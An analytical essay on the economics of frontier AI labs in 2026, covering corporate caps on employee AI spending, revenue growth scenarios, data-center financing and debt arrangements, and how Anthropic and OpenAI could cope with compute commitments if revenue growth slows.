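Uber's weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, but its total AI spending has been roughly stable since April. The cost per session on a single model, which excludes the effect of switching to newer models, fell by 52% from its June peak. Uber gets much more work from its agents for about the same money, so the labs have a large customer whose use has grown sharply without adding to their revenue.

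PYMNTS's *Tesla Pumps Brakes on In-House AI Usage* (2026) reported in July that Tesla would also limit each employee's AI use to $200 a week. In November Apple cut its limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day and considered $100, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026). The table converts the limits to yearly amounts, assuming 250 working days at Apple, and compares them with the average pay of a US software developer.

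| Limit per employee | Yearly amount | Share of average developer pay |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers: $200 a day | $50,000 | 34% |
| Uber: $1,500 a month for each tool | $18,000 | 12% |
| Tesla: $200 a week | $10,400 | 7% |
| Apple, some teams: $25 a day | $6,250 | 4% |

Employers pay AI firms 36% of developers' wages in the high case of the revenue ceiling and 2.5% in the low case. Apple's higher limit is close to the high case. If every US developer spent $50,000 a year, AI firms would collect $84 billion. But these are maximums, and most employees probably spend much less.

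Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have also capped employees' AI use, and that Amazon has scrapped a leaderboard that ranked employees by how much AI they used. Price increases have given companies another reason to cut back. TechCrunch's *The token bill comes due* (2026) reports that the travel company Priceline renewed a routine contract for the coding tool Cursor at four to five times the old price. Microsoft withdrew its developers' Claude Code licenses months after granting them.

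Most of these reports concern technology companies, which adopted AI early and had the most waste to remove. Customers as a group were still increasing their spending in the autumn, and Anthropic's existing customers were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier. But a company that has learned to halve the cost of a session can do it again with the next model, so limits and savings may slow revenue growth even where employees find AI very useful.

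### How much do users keep?

The happiest customers say AI is worth far more than it costs. SemiAnalysis spends about 30% as much on tokens as on its employees' pay. Nishball and colleagues at the firm say that tasks that used to cost thousands of dollars in working time now take minutes and a few dollars' worth of tokens. They say they would pay $150 per million input tokens and $750 per million output tokens for a fast version of Anthropic's Mythos, 30 times the list price of Opus at the time.

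They also say that AI lets SemiAnalysis gain market share from its competitors. Part of that gain is other research firms' loss. Once competitors buy the same tokens, the advantage shrinks, and the benefit passes to readers as better or cheaper research. The same is true of the trading firm Jane Street, which Dylan Patel says earns far more from its tokens than Anthropic does. One firm's trading profit can be large without making firms as a whole richer by that amount. Such customers might pay almost anything to use AI before their competitors do, but would pay much less once everyone has it.

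Ordinary customers describe smaller gains. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the founder of an infrastructure company with about 700 employees sees no problem with spending $24,000 a year per employee on tokens, given that engineers are paid $200,000 to $400,000. At those figures, AI pays for itself if it makes an engineer 6% to 12% more productive. He wouldn't mind spending $60,000 either, which would require a productivity gain of 15% to 30%.

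In WIRED's *‘Pretty Crazy’ Token Usage Is Testing Bosses’ Bet on AI*, the communications company 8x8 says its annual bill for Claude is well below what it saves. But Joel Neeb, the executive in charge, expects costs and savings to even out eventually as more employees use AI and apply it to more complicated work. Companies often start with the tasks where AI saves the most, then add others until the last one is barely worth its cost. The early tasks still bring in more than they cost, but the average gain per dollar falls as spending rises.

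Consumer surplus is the value that buyers receive beyond what they pay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for American users of generative AI in a 2025 Wall Street Journal article. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to go without these tools for a month, and the average answer was $98. Across 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning only $6.5 billion a year from customers worldwide at the end of 2024.

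Labs couldn't have collected anything like $97 billion. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The question also covered all generative AI at once, whereas a user whose chatbot becomes too expensive can switch to another. Still, the estimate shows that revenue can badly understate what consumers gain, since most of them pay nothing.

For businesses, it is less clear how the value is divided. Dylan Patel said in August that users receive most of the value of AI. Nishball and colleagues, including Patel, had written in May that the labs were capturing "all the value now, from almost none last year". The statements are compatible if the second is only about how value is divided among the companies that supply AI, which is how most of the article reads. Neither includes a number for customers' share. The high case assumes that sellers receive half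 the value, which is already a large share when customers can choose between at least two good models and several cheap ones.

### What if revenue kept tripling?

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is already about a thousandth of the world economy. You and Bye calculate that if it kept growing about tenfold every two years, slightly faster than tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast. With exact tripling, the path from August 2026 looks like this:

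| August | Combined revenue per year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $105 billion | Above the high case for US developers |
| 2027 | $315 billion | |
| 2028 | $945 billion | Over half the high case for US office work |
| 2029 | $2.8 trillion | Above the high case for US office work |
| 2030 | $8.5 trillion | Above the high case for office work worldwide |
| 2031 | $26 trillion | About half of today's wages worldwide |
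| 2032 | $77 trillion | Most of today's world output |

On this path, revenue would reach the limit of what customers can pay long before 2032. Businesses pay for AI out of sales or cost savings, and households pay out of income. If AI adds nothing to total output, each extra dollar for the labs has to come from someone else's wages, profits or sales. That can continue for a few years while AI revenue is small, but not once its yearly increase is comparable to the incomes it draws on.

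The other possibility is that AI makes the economy grow much faster. Suppose customers pay half of what they gain. If revenue rose from $2.8 trillion in 2029 to $8.5 trillion in 2030, the value delivered would rise from $5.7 trillion to $17 trillion. If that increase were all new goods and services, AI alone would add about 10% to today's world output in one year, several times the usual growth rate. If it were all lower labor costs, with no new output, employers would save more than a fifth of all the wages they now pay.

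Neither is impossible, and better AI would raise the ceiling by doing work that people can't do. But if AI's effects on productivity stay small, revenue is unlikely to keep tripling for several more years. The labs can probably triple their revenue once more, to about $315 billion, without the rest of the economy changing much. By the fourth tripling, AI's effects on output or wages would be large enough to see easily in economic data.

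## How large is the financing gap, and could revenue close it?

Companies may have to borrow about $5 trillion between 2024 and 2029 to build the data centers they plan. If OpenAI and Anthropic triple their revenue in each of the next two years, they could pay the rent on roughly 50 gigawatts of compute by August 2028. They and the owners of that compute would still need outside financing for most of the next round of building. Lenders were still providing it in autumn 2026, but they were charging more and had more doubts about weaker borrowers.

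The financing gap is the part of data-center investment that companies can't cover with their own cash flow and have to borrow or raise from shareholders.

### How much must companies borrow?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel gave SemiAnalysis's forecast of about $11 trillion of capex from 2024 to 2029. Builders would pay $6 trillion from cash and borrow the other $5 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects $10.3 trillion of investment in the US from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. By comparison, railroad investment peaked at 2.2% of US GDP and internet and telecom investment at 1.1%, according to a chart in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026).

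The two totals are similar, but they cover different places and periods. SemiAnalysis's forecast works out at $1.8 trillion a year and seems to cover the whole world. Van Nieuwerburgh's is $1.3 trillion a year for the US alone. He expects the US to finish 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. Most of the rest of his total presumably goes into another 118 gigawatts that companies will finish later.

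Debt makes up about 45% of the money in SemiAnalysis's forecast and 40% in Princeton's summary of a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh. The 40% share would be $4.1 trillion of his $10.3 trillion.

SemiAnalysis's total implies that capex would grow much more slowly in 2029, or even fall. The largest hyperscalers spent at least $650 billion in 2024 and 2025 combined. Dylan Patel expects capex of a little over $1 trillion in 2026, about $2 trillion in 2027 and $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2028. Subtracting these amounts from the total leaves $3.3 trillion to $4.4 trillion for 2029.

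### Capex has overtaken operating cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before they invest. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' combined operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year, while their cash spending on property and equipment was growing about 70%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

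*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of the year and took in $542.9 billion. This was the first shortfall in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over after capex. This year they also paid shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and buybacks, so they needed about $65 billion from savings, lenders or new shares.

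The companies can't save much more by paying shareholders less. They have already cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, and the remaining amount equals about 2% of their capex.

Free cash flow in the third quarter was worse than Epoch AI's trend implied. Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) gives figures of −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and +$18.6 billion for Microsoft. The trend implied that Alphabet would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet had unusual costs, including a $5.2 billion European Union fine, but its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine. Across the four companies, cash capex rose 108% from a year earlier, while operating cash flow rose only 10.4%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026).

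These numbers make SemiAnalysis's $6 trillion of cash look optimistic, though possible. The five hyperscalers' operating cash flow is about $724 billion a year. If it grows 23% a year and all of it goes into data centers, they will provide about $4.1 trillion from 2026 through 2029. Adding the $650 billion from 2024 and 2025 brings the total to $4.7 trillion, so labs, chipmakers and other builders would have to supply the other $1.3 trillion. If cash flow grows only 10% a year, they would have to supply about $2 trillion.

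### What could revenue pay for in 2028?

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August 2026. In two years, it would reach $420 billion if it doubled each year, $945 billion if it tripled and $1.68 trillion if it quadrupled.

Dylan Patel forecasts that the two labs will have 30 to 35 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and he calls 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028 a very aggressive goal. At the usual annual rent of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, 50 gigawatts would cost $500 billion to $750 billion a year, and 100 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

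Labs can't spend all their revenue on compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure and had an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which leaves about 27% for other costs. The table assumes that both labs spend 27% of their revenue on other costs and the rest on renting compute.

| Revenue growth per year | Run rate in August 2028 | Available for compute | Capacity the labs could rent | Revenue as a share of 2028 capex |
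|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $420 billion | $310 billion | 20–31 GW | 11–14% |
| 3 times | $945 billion | $690 billion | 46–69 GW | 24–32% |
| 4 times | $1.68 trillion | $1.23 trillion | 82–123 GW | 42–56% |

If revenue only doubles each year, the labs would struggle to pay for the capacity Patel expects them to have at the end of 2027. Tripling would cover 50 gigawatts, except near the top of the rent range. Quadrupling would cover 100 gigawatts at rents of up to about $12 million per megawatt a year. But Patel thinks the labs would have to pay at least $25 million per megawatt to get that much compute. At that rent, 100 gigawatts would cost at least $2.5 trillion a year, more than their revenue in any of the three cases.

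Well before 2028, adoption and the value customers receive could limit revenue growth to less than a tripling each year. To match the full $3 trillion to $4 trillion of capex, revenue would have to grow 5.3 to 6.2 times in each of the two years.

Paying rent on existing compute is also much easier than paying for new compute. Suppose revenue triples each year and the labs use 50 gigawatts in August 2028. To see how much the industry could fund by itself, treat the labs and the owners of their data centers as one company with no debts. Each gigawatt brings in $18.9 billion a year. Other costs take 27% of that, and power and upkeep take $0.9 billion, which leaves $12.9 billion. A new gigawatt costs $41 billion, so

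$12.9 billion ÷ $41 billion ≈ 0.31.

Each gigawatt in use therefore pays for about a third of a new one every year. The company could grow from 50 to about 66 gigawatts in a year on its own money. To double its capacity, it would need outside investors to provide 69% of the cost, and to triple it, 84%. These figures leave out interest and repayments on existing debt, which would increase the need for outside funding.

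Slower building would close the gap sooner. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 90 to 100 gigawatts in 2029 to a little over 200 already in place, an increase of just under 50%. On the same assumptions, the industry could pay for that itself if it earned an average of about $28 million per megawatt a year. In July 2026, Anthropic was earning about $22 million per megawatt across all its capacity, and OpenAI about $12 million. The rating agency S&P expects a similar timetable, according to Yicai, with combined free cash flow at the five hyperscalers and SpaceX negative in 2026 and 2027 and recovering by 2029.

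### Why companies spend more than they earn

A large financing gap isn't in itself a sign of failure, because borrowing to build can be profitable. Suppose a company has $41 billion and spends it on a gigawatt of compute. It rents out the compute for $12.5 billion a year, and the yearly cost is about $9.1 billion, including an 8% return for investors, which leaves a profit of $3.4 billion. If lenders will accept 8%, the company can borrow another $41 billion, build a second gigawatt and earn another $3.4 billion a year. The loan gives the company a $41 billion financing gap and doubles its profit.

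If the rent were only $8 billion, each gigawatt built with borrowed money would lose $1.1 billion a year. What matters is whether a new gigawatt earns more than it costs, including the cost of financing, and that can't be determined from the size of the gap.

Borrowing at very high rates can make sense when expected returns are very high. Dylan Patel imagines Anthropic paying 20% interest to build its own capacity, because that would still be cheaper than renting from SpaceX at $50 million per megawatt. He is right if chips last five years, because owning a gigawatt at 20% interest would then cost $12.8 billion a year, compared with $50 billion to rent at SpaceX's price.

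This argument's weakness is that builders borrow against expected returns, and nobody yet knows what this generation of chips will earn after its first contracts end. Brooks (2026) notes in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* that US companies outside finance also invested more than they saved during the technology bubble of the early 2000s. Many of them presumably expected high returns too.

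The hyperscalers can withstand disappointing AI revenue for a while. All five were profitable when Epoch AI examined their accounts in June, and Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). But Phillips points out that the boom now depends on outside investors' willingness to fund it. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after its third-quarter results, although its revenue and adjusted earnings had beaten forecasts. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after its own results.

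### How Anthropic got $50 billion of equipment and buildings

A young company with large past losses can't easily borrow tens of billions of dollars in its own name. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got around this. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors had arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

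The larger part pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the purpose, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, so Anthropic doesn't borrow the money itself. Its lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several global banks, provide much of the money. They pay it out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in step with the chips that secure it.

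The debt has three parts, or tranches, with different protection:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom backstop | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

A backstop is a promise by a stronger company to cover part of the loss if a borrower or tenant stops paying. Broadcom, which helps design the TPUs and profits when Anthropic uses more of them, has promised up to $29 billion, which it has to provide only if Anthropic defaults.

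The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B amounts to $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. The backstop could be saving at most that much on the A2 tranche, because part of the gap reflects A2 investors being repaid before B investors. The B tranche is small, but it shows that some investors would lend based on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips.

To house the chips, five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. For the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, and Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in exchange for its promise.

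The five projects borrowed about $10.6 million per megawatt of computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates for buildings and power supply total $15.6 million per megawatt, so debt would cover about 68% of that cost, close to the 70% he gives as typical for data centers.

Hyperscalers use similar arrangements for some of their own sites. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common version, in which a hyperscaler owns a minority stake in a separate company, signs a long lease with it and may guarantee some of its obligations. The separate company borrows the money, and most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

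Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute growth, at least if established companies will carry part of the risk. The Anthropic deals are good evidence for this, because lenders committed the money when Anthropic was much smaller than it is now.

It is less clear that this method can grow as fast as the labs want. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend the chip financing to be the first in a series covering more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt and $580 billion of backstops. Broadcom wouldn't be liable for all the backstops at once, because its exposure shrinks as tenants pay, but investors would have to trust a far larger guarantee than the one it has made for Anthropic.

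### Lenders became more cautious in the autumn

Borrowing became harder soon after Epoch AI published its conclusion in August. Companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI debt in September, down from $113 billion in June, according to Parekh.

At first the main problem was the amount of debt. Portfolio managers told Reuters in September that they didn't expect hyperscalers to default, but wanted better terms to buy more AI bonds because there were already so many (*Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, 2026). Funds usually limit how much they lend to any one industry, and the AI share of the main index of highly rated US corporate bonds rose from 2.73% at the start of 2025 to 5.14% in late October 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). In early November, highly rated AI bonds paid 1.48 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, compared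 with 0.77 points for other highly rated corporate bonds.

Riskier borrowers had more trouble raising money. Wallstreetcn's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, describes four bond sales by lower-rated data-center developers between July and September. All four had to sell below face value, while only three of the previous ten had done so. CleanSpark, which is building a data center for Meta, offered 7.875% interest on $2.3 billion of bonds but still got only 98.5 cents on the dollar. Société Générale and two large Japanese banks had become more careful about data-center loans. However, no borrower had yet withdrawn a major deal.

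In October, investors considered $5 billion of debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. The terms included high interest rates and a provision about credit ratings, which *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) interprets as a sign that lenders were nervous. A few days later, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reported that financiers had begun to openly doubt whether all the AI spending could pay off.

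The strongest companies could still borrow heavily. MarketWatch reports that Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and others borrowed $67 billion between late October and November 5. Microsoft alone sold $25 billion of bonds in its first US dollar sale since 2017. By then hyperscalers had issued $296 billion of debt in 2026, above the $250 billion that Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year.

So far this fits Epoch AI's conclusion, since borrowers with strong backers could get money at a somewhat higher price. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with a November report in which several banking and credit sources told Reuters that some banks were reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from the leading technology companies (Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026)). Anthropic's deals depended on such guarantees. But the sources were anonymous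 and spoke just after a severe fall in technology shares, and reluctance to lend doesn't mean that deals failed. If the reluctance lasts, it will affect developers that need a loan to start building much sooner than it affects Microsoft.

Over the next few years, the amount AI companies need to borrow may matter more than banks' willingness to lend. Bank of America expects AI companies to raise about $685 billion in credit markets in 2027, 31% more than in 2026, and expects that to be the peak. Almost all of the increase would come from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than public bond sales. SemiAnalysis's forecast requires far more borrowing. Even if companies had raised $1 trillion by the end of 2026 and raised another $685 billion in 2027, they would still have to borrow about $3.3 trillion in 2028 and 2029, or nearly $1.7 trillion a year, about two and a half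 times Bank of America's peak.

The two forecasts can't both be right. Builders may find more cash than SemiAnalysis expects, or lenders may provide more than Bank of America expects. Otherwise the industry will build less. On these numbers, financing looks much more likely to limit compute in 2028 than in 2026.

### Does AI borrowing raise interest rates for everyone?

When large companies sell many more bonds, they have to offer higher interest to attract enough buyers. Some investors then sell government bonds to buy the corporate ones, so the government must pay higher interest too. Lenders base the rates on mortgages and business loans on the interest on US Treasury bonds, so those loans also become more expensive. Economists usually use "crowding out" to mean that government borrowing leaves less money for companies. Ma (2026), in *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury*,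 describes the opposite, where companies' borrowing raises the government's borrowing costs.

The interest rate on ten-year Treasury bonds reached 5% in September 2026. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said that competition for capital from the hyperscalers "partly explains" the rise (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). He also named stronger economic growth and the war with Iran as causes.

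Others think AI's part is small. Roytburg reports that the bond investor PIMCO calls the effect overstated and attributes most of the rise to the war and to expectations that Warsh would raise rates. Brooks, an economist, blames the federal budget deficit. He points out that through the first quarter of 2026, US companies outside finance still saved more than they invested, while the government borrowed heavily.

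That is good evidence that AI isn't the main cause, but it doesn't show that AI has no effect. Companies can remain net savers and still push rates up if they save less than before. Brooks's data also end before the hyperscalers' capex overtook their operating cash flow.

Another objection is that the supply of savings isn't fixed. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) points out that banks create new deposits when they lend, so a data center doesn't have to use money that would otherwise have gone to the government. Investors' willingness to hold long-term debt may be scarce, however, because such debt loses more of its value than short-term debt does when rates rise. If so, AI bonds could still raise long-term rates, but by less than they would if savings were fixed.

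The amounts also suggest a modest effect so far. Morgan Stanley forecasts almost $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, while Dwarkesh Patel puts US government borrowing at about $2 trillion a year. If AI borrowing reached $1.7 trillion a year in 2028, it would be nearly as large as the government's, and the effect would be much harder to dismiss.

Dylan Patel guesses that hyperscalers might pay 8% interest by 2029, about 2.5 percentage points more than now, and that everyone else's rates would rise by the same amount. He admits he is making up the number. It is also doubtful that other borrowers' rates would rise as much, because AI companies already pay a premium that others don't. If investors mainly worry about holding too many AI bonds, that premium could grow while other companies' rates hardly change.

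If his guess were right, the consequences would be serious. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that interest takes about 20% of US tax revenue, and that a one-point rise in interest rates would bring it to 25% within five years. By the same proportion, a 2.5-point rise would bring it to about a third. He thinks the US could manage by taxing data centers, but that countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria might default, because they have little tax revenue and must often borrow to repay old debt. He compares this with the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply. By his account, about 40 countries defaulted over that decade.

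Higher rates would also slow AI building less than many other kinds of investment. If investors wanted a 10.5% return instead of 8%, the yearly cost of a gigawatt would rise 8%, from $9.1 billion to about $9.9 billion. The same increase would add 24% to the yearly payments on a 30-year loan. Owners replace chips after about five years, so interest is a smaller part of the cost of chips than of a house or a power line.

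## What happens if revenue growth slows after the compute has been ordered?

Anthropic could probably pay its compute bills until the end of 2030 even if its revenue almost stopped growing in 2027. It has about $228 billion of cash and credit, over a third of it from selling shares in November 2026. OpenAI depends more on money it hasn't raised yet. If either lab stopped paying, cloud companies, chip suppliers and lenders would lose money, and many of them rely on both labs.

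### Ordering compute a year or two ahead

A data center takes a year or two to build, so a lab has to order compute before it knows how many customers will pay for it. Amodei explained the risk early in 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if he placed that order and revenue grew only fivefold each year, it would reach $250 billion and Anthropic would go bankrupt, which he said would happen even with revenue of $800 billion.

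In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says that a lab that buys too much compute goes out of business, while one that buys too little can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier. He plans with a "cone of uncertainty", a range of scenarios for the next one to two years. The range is wide because small differences in growth compound. A company that grows 5% a month is 3.2 times as large after two years, and one that grows 8% a month is 6.3 times as large.

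Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The most profitable order is large enough to cover demand with a probability of

cost of one unit too few ÷ (cost of one unit too few + cost of one unit too many).

In July, a gigawatt serving customers brought Anthropic about $54 billion a year in revenue, and a gigawatt usually costs about $12 billion a year to rent. Being one gigawatt short therefore costs $42 billion a year in lost profit, and having one too many costs $12 billion. The formula divides the shortage cost by the sum of the two costs, which gives 42 ÷ (42 + 12), or 78%, and favors a large order. But if a shortage lasts one year and a surplus lasts for a five-year contract, the result falls to 42 ÷ (42 + 60), or 41%. An extra gigawatt would also earn less than the average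 one, which lowers the result further.

The formula also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which is what Amodei worries about most. According to EconoTimes, he said at a December 2025 conference that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. Rao says the company wants to be toward the top of the range. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic orders the most compute it could still pay for in the low-growth scenario.

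OpenAI signed much larger contracts earlier. Dylan Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that in the second half of 2025 investors doubted OpenAI could pay for them. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, two of its suppliers, fell sharply, and for about four months companies refused to sign new deals with it. The doubts eased after OpenAI raised money. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank.

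Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic's caution was a mistake, because it later had to buy compute in a hurry from less reliable suppliers. The high price of short-term compute in the third quarter supports his view. Anthropic has since become much less cautious. *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors around the end of 2025 that it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. In its November filing, Anthropic projects $451.6 billion of purchase and lease costs, mostly for compute, by the end of 2030.

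### How fast does Anthropic's revenue have to grow?

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year and spends about $40 billion on compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic's compute cost rose to three or four times its current level, revenue would have to grow to

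$120 billion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 1.8 times, or $160 billion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 2.4 times,

its current level just to cover it. The table shows what would be left for other costs.

| Revenue growth | Yearly revenue | Left if compute costs $120 billion | Left if compute costs $160 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $102 billion | −$18 billion | −$58 billion |
| 1.8 times | $122 billion | $2 billion | −$38 billion |
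| 2.4 times | $163 billion | $43 billion | $3 billion |
| 3 times | $204 billion | $84 billion | $44 billion |

Anthropic's other costs, such as salaries and sales, take about 27% of revenue. They would add about $28 billion to the shortfall if revenue grew 1.5-fold.

The example leaves out Anthropic's cash and assumes the company keeps expanding its compute regardless of sales. Its contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, so most of the rise to $120 billion or $160 billion would be optional. The current $40 billion also includes expensive short-term compute that Anthropic hopes to replace.

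A harsher test is to assume that growth collapses and count only signed commitments. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters would total $81.7 billion on a "slowdown path". That total is consistent with the quarterly growth rate falling by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters. By the end, revenue would be almost flat at about $84 billion a year.

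In the first year, Anthropic would have about $60 billion left after other costs and would owe $70.7 billion, a gap of $11 billion. The remaining $381 billion due by the end of 2030 averages $117 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $84 billion, about $61 billion a year would be available, $56 billion less than the average payment. Over the whole period, Anthropic would be short by about $193 billion.

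Anthropic could just about pay that amount with the $228 billion available to it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts $146.7 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company then raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO. But if revenue fell by another sixth, the money would run out before 2031, and Anthropic would still owe about $449 billion for the years through 2045.

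OpenAI has less room to absorb a slowdown in revenue growth. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation that puts OpenAI's spending on compute and infrastructure at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI expected revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in over the five years. If revenue grew steadily between those two figures, it would grow 1.77-fold a year and total about $760 billion. If it grew 1.5-fold a year instead, it would total $475 billion, and the cash shortfall would roughly double to about $560 billion unless OpenAI spent less.

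### What can the labs cancel?

OpenAI's $856 billion is a forecast it can revise, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion consists of signed purchases and leases. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a newsletter's tally of public contracts that excludes data center leases, gives a closer comparison. It counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic.

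Anthropic can't easily cancel $441.7 billion of its compute commitments. OpenAI can cancel part of its $42.4 billion in contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras. Its suppliers' filings and company announcements don't show whether it can cancel the other $688 billion, which includes about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft.

Anthropic's filing describes its own terms in more detail:

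| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 | The same, or Microsoft fails to deliver a batch of capacity |
| SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Either side gives 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
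| Lambda, a neocloud | $34.9 billion of its contract | Lambda fails to secure a lease for its facility |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The minimums for the three big clouds average about $34 billion a year, half of Anthropic's current revenue.

Of the commitments Anthropic reported in early November, $213.8 billion were conditional or terminable. The conditions could help Anthropic if AI revenue slumped. Lenders would become cautious, some suppliers would fail to raise money, and Anthropic would no longer have to pay for capacity it didn't need. But it would have no control over which contracts ended, and it would get hardly any relief in the first year because so little of this money is due by September 2027.

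Anthropic secures data center space early but waits to commit to chips until it knows better what it needs. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a site, so waiting postpones most of the expense.

Anthropic can also postpone paying for some chips it already rents. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover chip rent, with interest added to the balance instead of due in cash. At 9%, $10 billion of postponed rent grows to $15.4 billion after five years.

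Subletting could recover part of the cost of compute that a lab can't cancel. Companies that lease data centers often resell the capacity as cloud services, and SpaceX rented out compute it didn't need at a large profit. But SpaceX did so during a shortage, and in a slump other labs would be looking for tenants too. If a lab paid $12 billion a year for a gigawatt and could sublet it for only $7 billion, it would still lose $5 billion a year.

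### What else could a lab do?

A lab can move compute from research to customers, but the extra capacity earns nothing if sales have slowed because customers don't want more tokens. Moving compute therefore helps much more when a lab has ordered too little than when it has ordered too much. Anthropic used less than a third of its compute for customers in the first half of 2026, so it has plenty to move. Rao says the compute that employees use internally could support billions of dollars of revenue.

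Amodei makes the same point with a simplified example. Suppose a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half to serve customers and half for research. If serving customers brings in $150 billion, the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If customer demand uses only $30 billion of the compute, revenue falls to $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion, but it has $70 billion of compute left for research. That research may produce a better model, which could bring demand back a year later.

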